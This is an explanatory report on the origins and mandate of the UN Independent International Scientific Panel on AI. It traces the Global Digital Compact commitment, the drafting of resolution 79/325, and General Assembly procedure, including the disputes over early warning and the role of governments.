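# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: origins and mandate

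## What the panel is and how the General Assembly creates such a body

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a United Nations body of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Each year the panel must produce one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also produce thematic briefs, shorter assessments of a single subject, when it thinks they are necessary. The report is mainly for governments, and the panel presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. The panel has no power to regulate. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and it examines only non-military AI.

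The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states sit, established the panel and fixed its tasks on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). On 12 February 2026, it appointed the 40 members, whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended. The February vote concerned only the list of members for a panel that the Assembly had already created, but the news agency AP (2026) reported that the Assembly had voted to "approve" a 40-member panel over US objections and that Guterres had established it.

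Diplomats also blurred the dates. In the UN (2026) summary of the February meeting, the US representative objects to the "establishment" of the panel as constituted, and the European Union's speaker welcomes its establishment, though the panel had been established nearly six months earlier. The difference matters politically because the resolution that sets the panel's tasks passed without any state calling for a vote, while the list of names went to a vote because the United States asked for one.

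Some sources give an earlier date of September 2024, when states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an annex to a broad statement on international cooperation called the Pact for the Future. The UN says on the panel's home page that creating the panel was one of the Compact's commitments, so CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil-society project on digital policy, dates the formal agreement to that month. But states still had to negotiate the panel's terms of reference, which say what a body is for, who sits on it and how it works.

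The steps in order:

- 22 September 2024: the Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future and the Compact, with the commitment to create the panel and the Dialogue.
- 26 August 2025: the Assembly establishes both and sets their tasks in resolution 79/325.
- 12 February 2026: the Assembly appoints the 40 members for terms of three years.
- 3 March 2026: the panel meets for the first time and elects Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs.
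- July 2026: the panel publishes its first report, a preliminary one, and the first Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- 2027: the next annual report is due at the Dialogue in New York, and the Assembly's review of the Compact is due at its 82nd session.

Under resolution 79/325, the Assembly may decide at that review whether the panel's terms of reference continue at all, although UN officials describe the panel as a "standing" mechanism. The review is due in the 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028, so the panel could end before its first members' terms do on 11 February 2029.

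### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a judgement by a group of experts on what the existing research, taken together, shows about a question. The panel's mandate calls for assessments of this kind, "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the resolution does not task it with running its own experiments. The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed published climate research for governments since 1988 without conducting its own research.

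The assessors' main work is weighing the evidence. Suppose a dozen studies measure whether AI tools make office workers more productive, and half find a large gain while the rest find almost none. The assessors have to decide whether the studies measured the same thing, which methods deserve more trust, and how confident anyone can be in an overall answer. They also have to identify what nobody has studied. A single scholar can do all this in a review article, but when a wide range of people have to stand behind the wording, governments with opposed interests are more likely to accept the result as a common starting point.

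At the February 2026 meeting, the United Kingdom's representative urged the new members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them. UN staff support the panel, but according to the FAQ they do not direct its scientific work, and its findings need no UN approval.

The resolution also calls for a report that is "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", meaning useful to policymakers without telling them what to decide. For instance, the panel can report that a common safety test misses a certain kind of failure, but governments decide whether the law should require a different test.

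Relying on existing research limits the panel in a field that moves as fast as AI. When a risk is new and nobody has published on it, assessors can only point out the gap. A yearly report can also become outdated before the next edition, but the panel can address a subject separately in a thematic brief.

### What a General Assembly resolution can and cannot do

The Assembly states its views and makes its decisions through resolutions. They are numbered by session, so 79/325 is the 325th resolution of the 79th session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The Pact for the Future, resolution 79/1, was the first of that session.

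For states, a General Assembly resolution is nearly always a recommendation, which each government can carry out or ignore. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook for delegates names one exception: decisions on what members pay into the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets.

Resolutions have more force inside the UN. The UN's page on the Assembly's powers cites Article 22 of the UN Charter, its founding treaty, which lets the Assembly set up the subsidiary organs it needs for its work. The Assembly also uses resolutions to give tasks to those organs and to the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General. It could therefore create the panel by resolution, without a new treaty for parliaments to ratify. But it could not oblige any state to fund the panel or act on its findings. It also could not make the panel a regulator of AI in member states, because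 the Assembly has no such authority itself.

A General Assembly resolution opens with unnumbered preambular paragraphs, which recall earlier resolutions and give the context. The numbered operative paragraphs that follow contain the decisions, and their verbs differ depending on whether a matter is internal to the UN. In the operative paragraphs of resolution 79/325, the Assembly "establishes" the panel and "requests" the Secretary-General to recommend its members, both internal UN matters. It only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to make voluntary financial contributions.

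### Adoption without a vote and by recorded vote

The Assembly usually adopts resolutions without a vote. The Swiss handbook describes this as the default for every draft, with a vote held only if someone requests one. Roughly 80 percent of resolutions pass this way, according to a UN guide for student conferences that simulate its meetings.

The UN General Assembly's record lists resolution 79/325 as "adopted without vote", which diplomats call consensus. Consensus means that no state found the text objectionable enough to demand a vote, whereas unanimity would mean that every state present voted the same way. A government can dislike several paragraphs of a draft, let it pass, and then record its reservations in a statement called an explanation of position. The record therefore does not show that all 193 governments were pleased with the resolution.

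If a state asks for a vote, a simple majority is usually enough. The UN's *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) require a two-thirds majority for a list of important questions, including peace and security, the admission of new members and the budget. Under the same rules, only votes for and against count, not abstentions. The February 2026 vote on the panel's members was 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, so 60 of the 119 votes counted would have been enough.

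Any representative may also ask for a recorded vote. The official record then lists how each state voted instead of only the totals, but the legal effect is the same. The reasons for asking are often political. The UN's *Action Phase*, another part of the guide for student conferences, gives several. For example, a government may want to show how strongly it feels or how isolated another government is. At the same February meeting, the Assembly appointed two people, one of them an American, to a UN oversight unit without holding a vote.

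States try hard to avoid a vote on a resolution they care about. Resolutions are mostly recommendations, so their effect depends on governments choosing to follow them, and those that voted against are less likely to do so. The preference for consensus also gives every delegation some leverage, because a single formal objection prevents it. Supporters therefore make concessions to the doubters. But a delegation that holds out too long may provoke the vote it was threatening, lose it, and have the majority withdraw those concessions.

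Wording that has passed by consensus also carries more weight in later negotiations. Negotiators call wording from earlier resolutions "agreed language" and often reuse it when they cannot agree on anything new. If the review of the Compact reopens the panel's terms, the August 2025 text will have that advantage over any rival draft.

### Co-facilitators, drafts and the silence procedure

For most resolutions, a single state writes the first draft and then looks for support. For some subjects, the Assembly instead asks its President to lead the negotiations, and the President appoints one or more ambassadors to run them. When two are appointed, they are called co-facilitators. They convene the meetings, write the drafts and look for wording that no delegation will block. The UN's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes* for the 79th session lists Sweden and Zambia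 for the talks on the Compact, and Germany and Namibia for the Pact. For the panel and the Dialogue, the President chose Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain on 8 November 2024.

Co-facilitators may begin with an elements paper, an outline of the points that a resolution might cover. After hearing states' views on it, they write a zero draft, the first full text. In 2026 the co-facilitators of a review of two other UN bodies worked this way, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Delegations then go through the draft in meetings called readings, often line by line, and propose changes. The co-facilitators issue a revised draft, "rev 1", and repeat the cycle with further revisions until no objections remain or time runs out. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists an elements paper each for the panel and the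 dialogue on 28 February 2025, a zero draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July.

Between revisions, negotiators may work from a compilation text, which gives competing proposals in square brackets, each with the name of the state or group that made it. The Swiss handbook illustrates the format with an invented resolution on the benefits of chocolate. The draft supports promoting "Swiss" chocolate, and a bracket after "Swiss" shows that the European Union and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, want the word deleted.

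A new revision combines edits requested by delegations with compromises the co-facilitators devise when those requests are incompatible. In the letter that accompanied rev 2 on 4 June 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had used states' proposed edits and their own "bridging proposals" for the points still in dispute. Comparing two successive drafts can therefore show what changed, but not, on its own, which government wanted the change.

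The last step before formal adoption is often a silence procedure. Ambassadors may have tentatively agreed on a text in New York but still need approval from their capitals. The co-facilitators circulate the text with a deadline, and if no state objects by then, it counts as agreed. A state that objects "breaks silence". For rev 4, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) gave governments until 1 p.m. the day after their letter of 17 July to object.

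During the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Assembly could not meet to vote, it could adopt a resolution if no state objected. Under the UN's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the President had to give states at least 72 hours to object, and a draft that drew no objection became a resolution. If a state objected, the President could send the draft back for more talks, and a revised version could go through the same process.

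Ordinarily, the silence procedure settles only the wording of a text, and the Assembly must still adopt it in a formal meeting. Someone must first formally submit, or "table," it, and after negotiations of this kind the President of the Assembly can do so in the President's own name. The President submitted the final draft on the panel this way, as document A/79/L.118, and the Assembly adopted it at its 89th plenary meeting.

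## The 2024 proposal and the commitment in the Global Digital Compact

### Calls for an "IPCC for AI"

Proposals for an international scientific body on AI predate the UN's by several years. In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). By the time it started work in June 2020, it had become the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 14 countries and the European Union. Its expert groups ran projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but it did not produce a regular assessment of the whole field.

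In October 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several policy experts proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, reviving the analogy with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Independent scientists would report regularly on the capabilities and risks of AI systems and leave policy to governments.

The UN itself started smaller, with Guterres suggesting a high-level advisory body on AI in a May 2023 policy brief on the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a page that follows the negotiations. That body later proposed the scientific panel.

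### The International AI Safety Report

While the UN was still discussing a panel, another group of governments set up its own scientific assessment. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now also co-chairs the UN panel, to produce a report on the state of the science. An interim edition came out in May 2024. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

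More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Over 30 countries and international organisations back the project, and their nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes in. The British government provides the secretariat. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. It describes what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can reduce those risks, but largely leaves out the benefits.

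A UN body could involve more countries and cover AI's uses as well as its risks. About 160 of the UN's 193 members nominate nobody to the Bletchley project, and a report on risks is little help to a health ministry that wants to know whether AI can read X-rays in clinics without a radiologist. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), an analysis of the Compact's drafts, reports that developing countries wanted states to treat AI as a global good during the negotiations. China had a further reason to prefer the UN. After the Compact's adoption, China's foreign ministry called for digital governance with the UN as the "main channel", according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), published by Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation.

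### The Advisory Body's interim report and the American reply

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in their personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official responsible for AI policy, and James Manyika, a Google executive.

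The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had two months to produce its first report, an interim one. The law professor David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, dates the report to 21 December 2023 and reads it partly as an attempt to claim a role for the UN. The body deliberately proposed no institution in the report. It listed seven functions that an institution, or a network of them, should perform, with regular assessment of AI's future directions and implications at the top.

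An independent process led by experts would issue findings, "say every six months", on where AI was heading. It would produce shared risk assessments and arrange with companies for access to information. The members also wanted horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and a report on risks that cross borders. They thought a body could be doing this work within six to twelve months.

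The interim report treated responding to danger as a separate function, under its sixth heading. There the members called for a global capability to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses, and cited the World Health Organization's tracking of disease. They expected an emergency response capacity to take about three years to set up. The interim report proposed neither ad hoc reports on new risks nor quarterly digests, but it contained both elements of an early-warning role, in different places.

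At a briefing for member states on 25 March 2024, the Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months and give states early warning of potential risks, according to Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

The United States answered in writing that any new panel, fund or mechanism would be premature, citing duplication and the state of the science. It argued that the IPCC could succeed because climate researchers already agreed on a lot when it began. AI researchers, it said, disagreed even about what kind of evidence would support a strong claim about current or future systems, so a panel's "consensus" would only reflect the intuitions of whichever experts the UN picked.

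This objection is serious for a panel that has to agree on a single view. It is weaker for a panel that is allowed to report disagreement, as Bengio's team did in May 2024 when it set out where experts differed on the pace of progress and the likelihood of extreme risks. But in either case, when experts are divided, the choice of members affects which disagreements the panel treats as serious.

The Americans also asked the Advisory Body to make clear that its final report was not a recommendation for action in upcoming UN negotiations. By then, states were about to start negotiating the Compact.

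### The final report: members, independence and outputs

The Advisory Body released its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact, according to a United Nations press release (2024). The report's first recommendation was to create an independent international scientific panel, and this time the Advisory Body described the panel's design in some detail.

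The proposed panel would start with 30 to 50 members, who would volunteer their time and serve in their personal capacity. States could nominate candidates and experts could nominate themselves, as with the Advisory Body. The selection would have to balance regions, genders and disciplines. The panel would run for three to five years at first, and the Secretary-General would review it before any extension. It would meet online and perhaps twice a year in person, and it could form working groups with extra members.

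The Advisory Body was most specific about the panel's independence in reaching findings and conclusions. The panel would do this itself, although a proposed UN AI office and agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO would supply staff. A steering committee would set the research agenda and oversee resources. The proposal did not specify who would sit on that committee, and whoever chooses a panel's questions has considerable influence over what it finds.

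The Advisory Body recommended three outputs:

- An annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would identify where scientists agreed on trends in the technology and where they needed to do more research.
- Quarterly digests of research on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education.
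- Ad hoc reports when something new called for one, above all a new risk or a serious gap in how AI is governed.

The quarterly digests were therefore about opportunities and, despite their frequency, were not meant as a warning system. The ad hoc reports came much closer to one, since the panel could issue them whenever a new risk appeared. But the recommendation set no threshold for issuing one, no deadline and no duty for governments to respond. The Advisory Body also proposed that governments share information about serious AI incidents in a separate policy dialogue, which would meet twice a year.

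The members wanted the panel to collect and explain existing work, not necessarily to do its own research. They named likely partners, including the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI and Bengio's report. They also looked at the IPCC and at UN bodies on atomic radiation and biodiversity, and concluded that none could be copied directly.

### From the zero draft to the third revision

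States were negotiating the Compact during the same months. The co-facilitators, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, released their first full text on 1 April 2024, a week after the Advisory Body's briefing. This zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* gives the panel a more active role than any other draft. The panel would issue reports every six months and, "as necessary, provide early warning". It would also help develop shared definitions and methods of assessment, and support academic partnerships. The Advisory Body had just presented the six-month reporting interval and the warning task to states, so the co-facilitators very probably took both from its briefing.

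Eneström and Milambo revised the text after a first reading on 2 and 3 May and written comments from delegations, according to IISD (2024). In Rev 1 of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), ready by the middle of May, the panel would "issue reports", but no longer at a set interval. The co-facilitators kept the reference to horizon scanning but deleted early warning, which now appeared only in a commitment on data systems for natural disasters. They also widened the panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies" and replaced the annual dialogue with a contact group of government officials responsible for AI safety.

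The draft does not show who wanted early warning left out. The United States is an obvious candidate because it had already publicly opposed any new panel, but other governments may also have been wary of a UN body that could raise an alarm about technology developed in their countries.

On 26 June, the co-facilitators narrowed the panel's subject to AI again. Rev 2 of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was the first draft to include "balanced geographic representation". It also gave the panel a fixed schedule of annual reports and the task of helping to identify knowledge gaps and "areas of emerging opportunities and challenges". That task was the closest remaining provision to early warning. The word "opportunity" was dropped from the description of the assessments, which now covered only impact and risk. The contact group became an annual dialogue of member states, informed by the panel's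 reports. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) describes the language of the whole draft as lighter in some places and stronger in others, which also fits the changes to the panel.

Rev 2 also changed the aim from promoting scientific "consensus" on AI, the wording in the zero draft and Rev 1, to promoting scientific "understanding", which later drafts kept. The new word fits the American argument that consensus did not exist, although again the drafts do not show who asked for it. Over the same period, the description of the UN's role in AI governance weakened from "central" to "vital", then "critical" and finally "important".

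The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, placed the panel "within" the UN rather than "under the auspices of" it, as earlier drafts had, and added "independent" to its description. It restored opportunities to the list of assessments. It also removed the annual reports, the horizon scanning and the knowledge gaps, leaving no named or dated outputs, and no longer required the dialogue to be annual.

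Surasky thinks each of these changes made the text less precise or narrowed its scope. This is right for the outputs, but "within the United Nations" is arguably firmer than the wording it replaced, because the UN can lend its auspices to a body that another organisation runs.

### The broken silence and the adoption

Eneström and Milambo sent Rev 3 to governments on 12 July under a silence procedure. Delegations had 72 hours to object, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), and the deadline was 3 p.m. on 16 July. Many objected. Surasky names the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, and says there were others. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation counts more than ten states that broke silence on the Compact before the summit.

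According to Surasky, the states that broke silence reopened the parts of the text on internet governance and the follow-up to the Compact, as well as all the paragraphs on AI governance, including the two on the panel. He also writes that the United States and China had opposing views on how AI should develop, that the European Union was more willing than either to restrict it, and that members of the Group of 77 disagreed among themselves. None of this shows what a particular state disliked about the panel, or even that it opposed the panel, since a government could have broken silence because it found the text too weak.

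Outsiders had trouble following the dispute. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), civil-society groups complained on 19 July that Rev 3 was the first revision the UN had not published. The draft leaked, though the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page now lists it with the others. According to *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the internet policy research group DNSRF, the UN held another open consultation on 22 August, and an unofficial copy of the fourth revision appeared six days later.

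After two more months of talks, the commitment on the panel was almost the same as in July. ITU reproduces the final paragraphs, renumbered 56 and 57. The final text adds "Independent" to the panel's name. The larger change is that it drops Rev 3's statement that the panel's work "could" inform the Dialogue. States agreed to create both bodies without agreeing that one would report to the other.

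The proposal to fund AI in developing countries had a similar history. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators proposed a global fund that would launch in 2025 with a target of 100 million dollars. In the final text, states only ask the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing. They ask him to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund, which shows that negotiators knew at least some of the Body's conclusions. They included no similar reference to the Body's design for the panel.

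The last challenge on 22 September came from Russia, which proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future with Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. The amendment, which did not concern AI, would have barred the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports.

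### What paragraphs 56 and 57 mean

In paragraph 56(a), states committed to "establish, within the United Nations" a scientific panel, leaving its creation to a later act. The words "within the United Nations" ruled out a foundation or a group of willing governments, but the Assembly, the Secretary-General's office or an agency such as ITU could still host the panel.

Under the Compact, the panel must be "multidisciplinary". Assessing AI's effects on wages, elections or medical care takes economists, political scientists and doctors as well as computer scientists, so a panel drawn from one field would miss much of the evidence. The Compact does not list the disciplines or set a minimum for any of them. It also does not define "independent", which could mean independent of governments, AI companies or the UN's own staff. Each meaning would need different rules on nominations, conflicts of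 interest and the approval of reports.

"Balanced geographic representation" is a familiar UN requirement that can be applied in several ways. The UN divides its members into five regional groups, and a panel could have equal numbers from each group or numbers in proportion to how many countries each contains. A person's country can also be unclear, since an Indian scientist at a laboratory in California might count toward India or the United States. The Advisory Body had also wanted gender balance, but paragraph 56 covers only geographic balance.

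The panel's purpose is to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". An impact assessment covers the effects AI has or is likely to have, such as a fall in hiring for entry-level office jobs. A risk assessment estimates how likely a possible harm is and how bad it would be. An opportunity assessment covers what AI could achieve and what stands in the way, such as whether farmers could use a crop-disease tool without a reliable internet connection. Because the text names all three, a report covering only dangers or only benefits would not fulfil the commitment.

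The paragraph ends with a list of sources the panel should draw on: existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks. This steers the panel towards synthesis and, at least in principle, addresses the complaint about duplication.

In paragraph 57, states ask the President of the Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators during the 79th session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-facilitators would identify the "terms of reference and modalities" for the panel and the Dialogue through talks between governments and consultations with others, and the Assembly would then adopt the result. Rev 2 had mentioned the panel's "composition, functioning and review". The final wording, "establishment and functioning", is broader and comes from the zero draft.

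The negotiators of 2025 therefore had to decide how many members the panel would have, who would choose them, how long they would serve, how often the panel would report, who would pay for it, and whether it could comment between reports. Paragraphs 56 and 57 also do not limit the panel to non-military AI. Rev 2 had such a limit in its introduction to the AI section, and in Rev 3, according to Surasky, the co-facilitators put an exclusion for military matters among the Compact's opening paragraphs.

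The table compares the Advisory Body's design with the commitment that states adopted three days later.

| Feature | Advisory Body, final report | Compact, paragraphs 56 and 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 to 50 at the start, in their personal capacity | No number |
| Selection | Nominations by states and by candidates themselves; balance of region, gender and discipline | Multidisciplinary, with balanced geographic representation; no procedure |
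| Independence | Covers findings and conclusions in particular | Part of the panel's name; no definition |
| Regular outputs | Annual report and quarterly digests | Assessments, with no schedule |
| New risks | Ad hoc reports | No separate output |
| Support | UN AI office and UN agencies | Not settled |
| Duration | 3 to 5 years, then a review by the Secretary-General | Not settled |
| Link to a policy dialogue | The dialogue discusses the panel's reports | None stated |

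The Compact as a whole did get a review date, which later became important for the panel. The zero draft proposed a high-level review every two years from the 80th session, but states settled on a single meeting in the 82nd.

### Would the panel duplicate existing work?

The US government made the fullest case for relying on existing institutions in its reply to the interim report. It argued that UN agencies and other forums were already doing important work on AI, and that states should strengthen these institutions where they found gaps. It also argued that specialists would handle AI better than a general body, because AI's risks and benefits depend on how people use it. For instance, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could study AI in weather forecasting.

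Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint for AI* cites a count of about 450 AI governance initiatives. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI Governance*, the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, accepts that neutral scientific advice could help governments but warns against spending the UN's limited resources on work that others already do.

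The Advisory Body had two replies. The first was that specialised agencies see only their own part of the subject. It cited a survey of 57 UN entities, 44 of which answered and reported 50 documents on AI governance. It concluded that no agency had a mandate to deal with AI as a whole. The US proposal would have produced good studies of AI in farming and forecasting, but it is hard to see which agency would have examined a general-purpose model that people use for both.

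The better-known reply was that existing AI initiatives excluded many countries. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent ones from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the G7's ministerial statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries, including the United States, had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western and other states.

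The figure is weaker evidence than its frequent use suggests. The sample leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, in which far more countries took part, and includes the G7 and the G20, which are small by design. More importantly, the seven initiatives are principles, declarations and a treaty negotiation, not scientific assessments. The figure therefore shows which countries were missing when governments discussed rules, but is only indirect evidence of their absence from the science.

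The International AI Safety Report is a better comparison, and on participation it supports the Advisory Body's conclusion. Its membership extends beyond the West, since the 30 countries with nominees include Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but more than 160 governments have no nominee. Those governments can read the report for free but have no say over who writes it or which questions it covers.

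A UN panel only partly improves on this. It has 40 members, so more than 150 countries still have no national on it. But those countries gain a vote on its terms of reference and membership, and a right to question its findings at the UN.

Some overlap between assessments may be worthwhile. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank that studied the options while states were negotiating the Compact, argued that no single assessment could do everything, because broad participation slows a process, wide coverage makes it less coherent, and strict reliance on peer-reviewed research excludes the most recent information, which AI companies hold. Carnegie therefore favoured several complementary assessments, including a UN process that would involve governments closely and give the findings political legitimacy.

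On that view, the risk of duplication is greatest in assessing the dangers of the most advanced models, where Bengio's team already produces a detailed report and the UN would look for authors among many of the same people. The risk is much smaller for AI's effects on farming, schooling or public health in poorer countries, which that report hardly covers.

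## The negotiation of the terms of reference, January to August 2025

The Compact left nearly all of the panel's design to new talks, which Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain co-facilitated for eight months. Governments argued most about their own role. Developing countries wanted a formal channel for guiding the panel, and richer states opposed one. The co-facilitators proposed two structures that failed before governments accepted a third, in which the Assembly appoints the members and hears from them but has no stated power to instruct them.

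The talks opened with an informal consultation on 17 January, according to the UN's calendar. Companies, universities and civil-society groups could send written comments from 1 to 21 February and had a meeting on 18 February. Governments met again the next day. The elements paper followed on 28 February, a third consultation on 14 March and the zero draft on 19 March. Delegations went through the zero draft in five readings between 1 April and 12 May, and through rev 1 in three readings in late May. The calendar lists only one later meeting, on 11 June, about rev 2. The text changed a good deal after that, so delegations must have settled much of it in meetings the calendar doesn't list.

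Non-governmental participants had little access even to the early rounds. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that they were invited twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The calendar also lists two sessions, the second on 2 April.

### The developing countries' case for a government channel

The Group of 77, which has 134 members, negotiates at the UN together with China. In these talks, Iraq delivered the group's statements and Kenya negotiated on its behalf. At the first consultation, the Group of 77 (2025) spoke mostly about the digital divide and asked for a Dialogue with a strong intergovernmental foundation, and a month later it had a design for the panel.

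That design followed the IPCC. Government representatives would sit in a plenary, member states would elect a bureau to lead the panel, and independent scientists would carry out the assessments in working groups. In February, the Group of 77 (2025) also asked for annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports on emerging trends, much the same outputs as the Advisory Body had recommended. It went further than the Advisory Body by proposing that the panel could commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly about developing countries.

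On 14 March, the Group of 77 (2025) gave as its reason that the panel needed to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Governments find it harder to dismiss the panel's findings if they helped choose its questions. The argument is stronger for countries with few AI researchers, whose problems may otherwise never reach the agenda. But governments that can add questions to the agenda can usually also block them, and states that build or buy surveillance systems have obvious reasons to try.

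Richer states would not accept the risk. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he represented the bloc that wanted such a channel in UN negotiations on AI, so his account comes from one side. He describes the bloc's request as a "tenuous link" for administrative and governance guidance. In its own statements, the bloc asked for a full plenary of governments and an elected bureau, which is considerably more than he describes.

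Speed was another argument against copying the IPCC. Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Oweke puts the resulting cycle at six to seven years, compared with three years for IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity. If a panel on AI took six years, the systems it assessed would no longer be in use when it reported.

Both sides did agree to keep technology companies at a distance. According to Oweke, this got wide support because these companies fund much AI research and have little interest in funding work on the harm their products may do.

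### The elements paper and the loss of early warning

In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández summarised what they had heard so far and cautioned that the points listed were not necessarily proposed wording for a resolution. The panel would consist of independent experts, chosen through an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee. They would publish assessments at least once a year, ahead of the Dialogue, and could add specialised briefs at their discretion. The Dialogue could suggest subjects to them. A secretariat inside the UN would support the panel in coordination with UN agencies. The paper did not mention military AI.

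The co-facilitators also listed horizon scanning and "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" as tasks for the panel. The zero draft, which they issued on 19 March, replaced both with "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field", which the panel could produce without warning of any risks. No later draft restored either task.

The early warning task does not reappear in CADE's summary of rev 1, the later drafts or the final resolution. In rev 2 the co-facilitators also dropped the reference to timeliness. The early warning task had also dropped out of the Compact after its first draft a year earlier, in talks led by other ambassadors.

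It is unclear who wanted the deletion. The Group of 77 went through the elements paper point by point on 14 March and did not object to early warnings. If anything, its requests for special reports on emerging trends suggest that it would have supported them. Another delegation may have objected that day, or the co-facilitators may have cut the phrase themselves to avoid an argument. They made the change before the line-by-line readings began, so no bracketed compilation of those readings would explain it.

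The co-facilitators did keep the specialised briefs. The zero draft provided for "technical briefs" from working groups, and from rev 1 onwards the text allowed the panel to issue "thematic briefs" as it deems necessary. The panel can use these to publish a warning at any time, although no clause requires it to look for dangers. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), issued by Spain's foreign ministry on the day of adoption, still said that the panel would help countries "anticipate emerging challenges", but the adopted text, which Spain's own ambassador had overseen, did not include that task.

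### The zero draft's two committees

The zero draft split the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 people, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, eight from each of the five regional groups. Members of both would serve in their personal capacity for three years, renewable once. The first experts would serve only two years, so that the two committees would not turn over together. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the draft's paragraphs with comments from business.

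The experts would have nearly all the power. They would define the research areas, set up working groups, assign people to them and oversee everything the panel published. The elected advisers would "contribute" to that work. Developing countries thus got an election and guaranteed seats, but the seats were for individuals rather than governments and carried little power.

Under the same draft, the panel would produce one report a year on the main trends in AI research, along with assessments and technical briefs from its working groups. The co-chairs of the Dialogue would pass participants' suggestions to the panel. The Secretary-General would create a secretariat drawing on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the UN digital office), ITU and UNESCO. The draft still neither explicitly included nor excluded military AI. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in comments by CCIA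 (2025), a trade association of technology companies, do not limit the panel to non-military AI.

Civil-society groups criticised the Advisory Committee in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), dated 4 April and signed by seven organisations and three individuals. They pointed out that the draft did not explain how or when the advisers would contribute, or how much weight their views would have. They feared that an elected committee with such a vague role might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. They also asked that members keep declaring their interests throughout their terms, not only when nominated, and rev 2 included this.

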